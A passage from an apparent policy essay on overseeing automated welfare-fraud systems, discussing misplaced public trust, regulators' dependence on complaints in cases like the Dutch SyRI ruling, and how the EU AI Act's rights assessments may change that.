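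The preference for government control in the seven-country survey fits this view, though the preference was weak. Trust can also be a poor sign that delegation is working. Parviainen and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who face procedures they can't understand may make up for their lack of power by trusting the authorities too much. They present this as a theory and did not test it on claimants. If it is right, trust could be highest among the people least able to judge whether it is deserved.

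A more practical objection to delegating oversight is that courts and regulators often wait for someone to complain. Judges cannot start cases themselves, so campaign groups had to sue before a Dutch court could rule on SyRI. The Swedish regulator stepped in only after press reports. Delegated oversight therefore depends on a small number of people who notice a problem and have the time and money to pursue it. Claimants are the most likely to notice a problem but among the least likely to have the time or money.

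The Austrian data protection authority acted on its own initiative, and regulators could do so more often if they had the staff to inspect systems at random, as tax authorities do with tax returns.

The AI Act should reduce the need for complaints somewhat, because agencies will have to send their rights assessments to the regulator even if no one has complained. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, will be able to ask the regulator for documents, and the regulator must obtain them from the agency if necessary. A regulator that receives hundreds of assessments will still have to choose which to read closely, and complaints are the most obvious way to choose.
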